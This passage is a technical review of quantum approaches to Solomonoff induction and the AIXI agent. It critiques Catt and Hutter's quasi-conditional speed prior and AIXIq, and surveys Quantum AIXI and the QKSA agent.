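A more recent barrier applies to all quantum predictors, whether or not they use a speed prior. *Universal Inductive Inference of Quantum States* (Hiroka, Hsieh and Shirakawa, 2026) extends Solomonoff's problem to sources that emit one quantum system per round. An unknown program of at most s bits generates the circuit that prepares the systems, which may be entangled with one another. At a random round, the learner receives the past measurement results, the systems left over from those measurements and a description of the next measurement. It must produce a joint state that includes the next outcome, the next system and their correlations with the past. With probability at least 1 − δ, this state must lie within ε of the true one in trace distance, which is the largest difference in probability that any measurement could reveal.

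If computing time is unlimited, O(s/(ε²δ)) rounds are enough, regardless of how large each system is or how long it takes to prepare. The learner uses a mixture of everything that programs can prepare within a time limit, in which the true source has weight at least 2^(−O(s)). As in Solomonoff's theorem, this weight limits the total squared error over all rounds to O(s), so the average error falls as the number of rounds grows. For s = 100 and ε = δ = 0.1, the bound is 100,000 rounds, up to a constant factor.

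Hiroka and colleagues link the existence of an efficient learner to one-way puzzles. In these puzzles, an efficient quantum algorithm generates a question and a valid answer, but no efficient quantum algorithm can find a valid answer from the question alone, except with negligible probability. Checking an answer may take unlimited time. Their theorems use a weaker version, "infinitely-often" puzzles, which need to be hard only for infinitely many sizes.

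If these puzzles exist, no polynomial-time quantum algorithm can solve the general prediction task with any polynomial number of rounds. This holds even on average, when an efficient algorithm picks the source and the measurements. The proof uses a source that alternates between questions and their answers, so a learner that could predict the even rounds could solve the puzzles. Hiroka and colleagues leave the converse open for this task, so the task might be hard even if no such puzzles exist.

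They prove both directions for a narrower task, in which the learner sees only classical measurement outcomes and must sample the next one from its distribution. With close to s/(ε²δ) rounds, this task is hard on average if and only if infinitely-often one-way puzzles exist. If they don't exist, a quantum computer can approximately reverse any efficient sampling procedure. The learner reverses a procedure that picks a source generator at random, with shorter ones more likely, to sample the next outcome given the past ones.

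The narrower task is closer to Catt and Hutter's problem, though its sources may be quantum, while the speed prior's programs are classical. The existence of one-way puzzles and the #P-hardness of the speed prior are both unproved assumptions. But the first bears directly on prediction with limited error, unlike the argument from exact counting.

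## The quasi-conditional prior and the agent AIXIq

Predicting how past data y will continue requires the ratio S(yx)/S(y), where x is a possible continuation. Both S(yx) and S(y) are usually tiny, and the sampling algorithm can't estimate either well enough. Catt and Hutter therefore define a substitute, the quasi-conditional speed prior S'(x, y), which needs no division.

### Programs that receive the past

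If x has n bits, S' considers only n-bit programs. Each program receives y as input and counts if it prints y followed by x:

S'(x, y) = 2^(−n) · Σ 2^(−i) · L'_i, for i from 1 to n²,

where L'_i is the number of programs that succeed in phase i. Catt and Hutter's Algorithm 5 estimates these counts with the same circuit as their sampling algorithm. The running time is again O(n^4·k/ε²), but n is now the length of the continuation alone.

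Suppose the past is 1,000 random bits long and the continuation is 10 bits long. The fixed-length speed prior of yx involves 2^1010 programs, of which perhaps one prints the data. S' involves only 1,024 programs, so if any of them succeeds, the fraction that succeed is at least 1/1,024. A long random past doesn't make the probability small under S', because a program can copy the past from its input.

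The definition needs a longer time limit. If phase i allows i steps, a program has at most n² steps to print both y and x. A one-bit continuation allows only one step, so S' is zero for any past. After 10,000 bits of data, no program could finish unless the continuation had at least 101 bits. Making the number of phases depend on the combined length of y and x solves this problem and keeps the running time polynomial for a fixed ε.

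Algorithm 5 computes S' rather than the conditional speed prior, and this accounts for most of the exponential speedup that Catt and Hutter claim over the classical method for that prior. A classical computer can also compute S' by enumeration, which takes only 1,024 programs per phase for a 10-bit continuation. Longer continuations make enumeration slow, but they also make the probabilities small again, which makes Algorithm 5 even slower. If many programs agree on the continuation, the probabilities are larger, but then sampling programs on a classical computer works about as well as Algorithm 5.

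### A test on an alternating sequence

Whether S' is useful also depends on how close it is to the true conditional probability. Catt and Hutter conjecture that it approximates the conditional speed prior "sufficiently well" (Conjecture 6.6), but they neither prove this nor define how close is sufficient.

A simple test is the sequence 0101…01, which should continue with a 0. A short program that alternates forever prints the sequence and the 0 after it. To print a 1 instead, a program must also encode where the pattern breaks. For most lengths n, this takes at least about log₂ n extra bits, which is about 10 bits after 1,000 bits of data and 20 after a million. These extra bits lower the program's weight, so the true ratio increasingly favors the 0 as the pattern continues.

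Under S', by contrast, the odds against a break in the pattern do not grow with the evidence. A continuation of 100 bits leaves room for a simple program. One such program copies its input and then alternates, starting with 0, and another does the same starting with 1. The two have almost the same length whether the past has ten bits or a million, so breaking the pattern adds only a constant number of bits.

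Solomonoff's method learns by dropping from the sum any program that prints a wrong bit. In S', a program only has to reproduce the past, which it can do by copying. A program that continues every sequence with a 1 would have been wrong at half the positions in 0101…01, but it keeps its full weight. Some programs contain a rule for learning from their input, but their past successes don't raise their weight relative to programs that ignore the evidence.

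For a single next bit, the only programs are 0 and 1, and a classical computer can run both. Their forecast depends on what the chosen universal machine does with each. One could design a machine on which these two programs predict well, but the learning method would then have to be built into the machine. For an arbitrary universal machine, the conjecture fails this test if "sufficiently well" includes growing confidence in a simple pattern.

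### The agent AIXI

AIXI extends Solomonoff's method from prediction to action. At each time step t, the agent takes an action a_t and receives a percept e_t, which consists of an observation and a reward r_t. It chooses the action that maximizes its expected total reward up to a last time step m:

a_t = arg max over a_t, Σ over e_t, max over a_(t+1), Σ over e_(t+1), …, max over a_m, Σ over e_m, of (r_t + … + r_m) · w,

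where w is the sum of 2^(−|q|) over the programs q that print the percepts e_1…e_m when they receive the actions a_1…a_m as input. These programs are AIXI's hypotheses about its environment.

The agent evaluates this formula backwards from the last step, taking a maximum wherever it has a choice and a weighted sum wherever the environment responds. Suppose that after one action, the best plan earns 2 points with probability 0.75 and 6 points otherwise. The action's value is 0.75 · 2 + 0.25 · 6 = 3, so the agent chooses it over an action that earns 2.5 points for certain.

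The weight w covers the entire history, including percepts before time t. A program that outputs any past percept incorrectly contributes nothing, and this is how AIXI learns. The formula doesn't divide by the probability of the past, because that would scale all action values equally and leave the choice unchanged.

Catt and Hutter call AIXI optimal because no other agent does better in every possible environment. This is a weak form of optimality. In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2017) point out that AIXI may explore too little to overcome a bad prior, so its performance may not approach the best possible even in the long run.

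AIXI is also incomputable, by a version of the adversarial-sequence argument. If a program could compute AIXI's actions, an environment could run that program and give a reward only after the agent had deviated from the program's output.

Catt and Hutter remark that AIXI can still be "limit-computed", meaning that an algorithm can make a series of guesses that eventually settles on AIXI's action, though nobody can tell when it has settled. This remark needs correction, because Leike and Hutter prove it only for approximate versions of AIXI. The estimated value of each action converges, but if two actions have equal value, their estimates can keep overtaking each other forever. Leike and Hutter construct an environment in which one action earns a certain reward and another earns the same reward only if infinitely many searches all succeed. With a fixed rule for breaking ties, no algorithm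 can limit-compute the optimal policy there. They conclude that AIXI is not limit computable by default, although their hardness proof for AIXI itself is weaker than the one for this special environment.

The difficulty disappears for an ε-optimal agent, whose expected reward is less than ε below the best. An algorithm can refine its estimates of the values until each is within ε/2, then take the action with the highest estimate. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, treat agents with a fixed last time step, like the one in Catt and Hutter's formula, and again obtain limit computability only for ε-optimal versions. For any single m, a finite table could list the right actions, so the question is whether one algorithm can find the table for every m.

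### AIXI-Spd and AIXIq

Catt and Hutter obtain a computable agent, AIXI-Spd, by replacing w with the conditional speed prior of the percepts given the actions. AIXIq instead uses the quasi-conditional prior, which a quantum computer estimates with Algorithm 5. Conjecture 6.8 states that AIXIq is a good approximation of AIXI-Spd. The argument for it assumes that the quasi-conditional prior is close to the true conditional prior.

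AIXIq is closer to AIXI than AIXI-Spd is in that its programs, like AIXI's, receive the actions as input. AIXI-Spd instead divides the joint prior of actions and percepts by the prior of the actions, as if the actions were data to predict. Leike and Hutter stress that an environment in AIXI's theory is not a joint probability distribution over actions and percepts. They also require that a percept not depend on later actions. Catt and Hutter's formulas don't enforce this, so a program could use the tenth action to determine the third percept.

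Let |O| be the number of possible percepts, |A| the number of actions and b the number of bits per percept. Catt and Hutter give these time bounds:

AIXI-Spd: O(|O|^m · |A|^m · (bm)^4 · 2^(bm))

AIXIq: O(|O|^m · |A|^m · (bm)^6 · 2^(2|O||A|(m−t)))

The last factor for AIXIq comes from the permitted error ε. Catt and Hutter set ε = 1/(bm · 2^(|O||A|(m−t))) to keep errors from accumulating over the many possible futures, and the number of runs grows like 1/ε². They also set k to 100, which makes the chance of an error larger than ε negligible.

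Suppose there are 4 percepts and 2 actions, with b = 2 and m = 20. For AIXI-Spd, the exponent bm is always 40, which corresponds to testing about 10^12 programs in each phase. For AIXIq, the exponent is 16 times the number of remaining steps:

| Time step t | Exponent for AIXIq | Permitted error | Runs per phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 160 | 2^(−85) | 2 × 10^53 |
| 15 | 80 | 2^(−45) | 2 × 10^29 |
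| 18 | 32 | 2^(−21) | 7 × 10^14 |
| 19 | 16 | 2^(−13) | 10^10 |

Before the final step, AIXIq has the smaller exponent only at t = 18 and t = 19. At t = 18, the other factors more than cancel this advantage, since AIXIq needs about 600 times as many runs as there are programs. (AIXI-Spd's bound is somewhat too low, because the data in its conditional prior also include 20 bits of actions. With these, its exponent is 60.)

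The permitted error is stricter than Catt and Hutter's reasoning requires. There are (|O||A|)^(m−t) combinations of actions and percepts over the remaining steps, or 2^30 at t = 10, but their formula uses 2^80. With the smaller number, AIXIq's exponent at t = 10 would be 60, still more than 40.

Quantum counting would work better for the agent during most of its lifetime. If the programs receive the actions as input, quantum counting needs about 2^20 oracle calls per phase instead of 2^40 classical tests, regardless of the time step. It also keeps the relative error small and does not depend on either conjecture.

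### The claim of an exponential speedup

Catt and Hutter conclude that a quantum computer can compute AIXI-Spd exponentially faster in the number of bits per percept, b (n in their notation). They add that the time grows exponentially with |O|, |A| and m. The bound for AIXIq contains b only in a polynomial factor, but b and |O| are not independent.

An agent can number its possible percepts, so 4 percepts need only 2 bits each. Writing them with 100 bits each would raise the classical exponent from 40 to 2,000 and leave AIXIq's unchanged, but a classical agent could remove the 98 bits of padding. If b grows because the percepts carry more information, |O| grows like 2^b. With one byte per percept, there are 256 percepts, and AIXIq's exponent is 1,024 for each remaining step, compared with a classical exponent of 160 for all 20 steps together.

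Planning gets no quantum speedup either. Both bounds contain the factor |O|^m · |A|^m, which is about 10^18 in the example with 4 percepts. This overstates the work somewhat, because the past is fixed and the agent considers only possible futures. At t = 10, AIXIq still has to run Algorithm 5 separately for each of 8^11, or about 8.6 billion, combinations of actions and percepts.

### Learning from past percepts

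The quasi-conditional prior was meant to keep the past from making probabilities tiny. AIXIq doesn't achieve this, because its formula conditions only on the actions. Its programs receive a_1…a_m and must print all the percepts, including past ones. In the example, there are 2^40 programs and 2^40 possible percept sequences. If the percepts are random, the fraction of programs that print them is typically about 2^(−40) at most.

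At t = 18, the permitted error is about 420,000 times this large, so the guarantee is consistent with any ranking of the agent's actions. The actual estimates would be better than the guarantee, but they would take far more runs than testing every program.

At t = 19, AIXIq needs fewer runs than enumeration. But if one program prints a given percept sequence, the chance that any run in a given phase detects it is less than 4 percent. Most estimates would be zero, so the agent would usually have no basis for choosing.

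Regular percepts are easier to handle if the prior allows padding, because a short program that produces them then raises the fraction of programs that do so. But a classical computer could also estimate this fraction by running random programs.

Conditioning on the past percepts as well as the actions would avoid the small probabilities, but the agent would no longer learn. The programs would be only as long as the future percepts, which at t = 19 is 4 bits, so there would be 16 programs. Learning would fail for the same reason that S' fails on the alternating sequence. If the agent had pressed a button 18 times and never received a reward, a program that predicts a reward for the next press would keep its full weight, because it could copy the 18 failures from its input. AIXI learns because past percepts count toward a program's weight, which also makes the probabilities small.

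### Later quantum agents

Later proposals focus more on quantum environments than on faster computation. *Quantum AIXI* (Perrier, 2025) describes both the agent and its environment as quantum systems. The agent can act by changing the environment's quantum state directly or by measuring it. A measurement produces a percept but also disturbs the environment, so what the agent chooses to observe affects what happens next.

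Perrier replaces the prior too. Each possible quantum environment has weight 2^(−K), where K is the length of the shortest program that lets a universal quantum computer approximate it. If all measurements are compatible, as in classical physics, this agent reduces to AIXI. Like AIXI's prior, the quantum version is incomputable, and it doesn't penalize environments that take exponential time to simulate. Perrier suggests a measure that also counts resources such as quantum circuit depth, which would be a quantum counterpart to the speed prior.

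Perrier calls Quantum AIXI, an alternative to AIXIq, "impractical to implement" and leaves open whether its predictions converge to the truth. The paper states a convergence theorem under several assumptions but only sketches a proof. One obstacle is that nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, so each measurement uses up some of the evidence.

Another open question is when such an agent would outperform a classical one. Perrier's strongest example is an environment built around boson sampling, where a classical agent could not efficiently estimate the value of its actions unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. In environments with little entanglement, a classical agent can do nearly as well.

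The Quantum Knowledge Seeking Agent combines a quantum environment with a classical agent. Sarkar (2021) introduced the idea in *QKSA*, and Sarkar, Al-Ars and Bertels (2023) developed it in a conference paper of the same name. Their agent seeks information instead of rewards. It tries to identify an unknown quantum process and prefers actions it expects to change its current estimate the most.

Sarkar and colleagues note that their design, unlike Catt and Hutter's, does not assume that the agent has a quantum computer. They avoid the exponential number of programs by giving the agent a fixed list of known methods for reconstructing quantum processes from measurements. The agent weighs these methods using a formula that combines program length, energy, accuracy, memory and running time. No single trade-off between these factors suits every environment, so the agents make copies of themselves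 with small random changes to the formula. Sarkar and colleagues have released a working prototype. The short list of methods makes the agent feasible to run, but it cannot consider every computable environment, as AIXI does.
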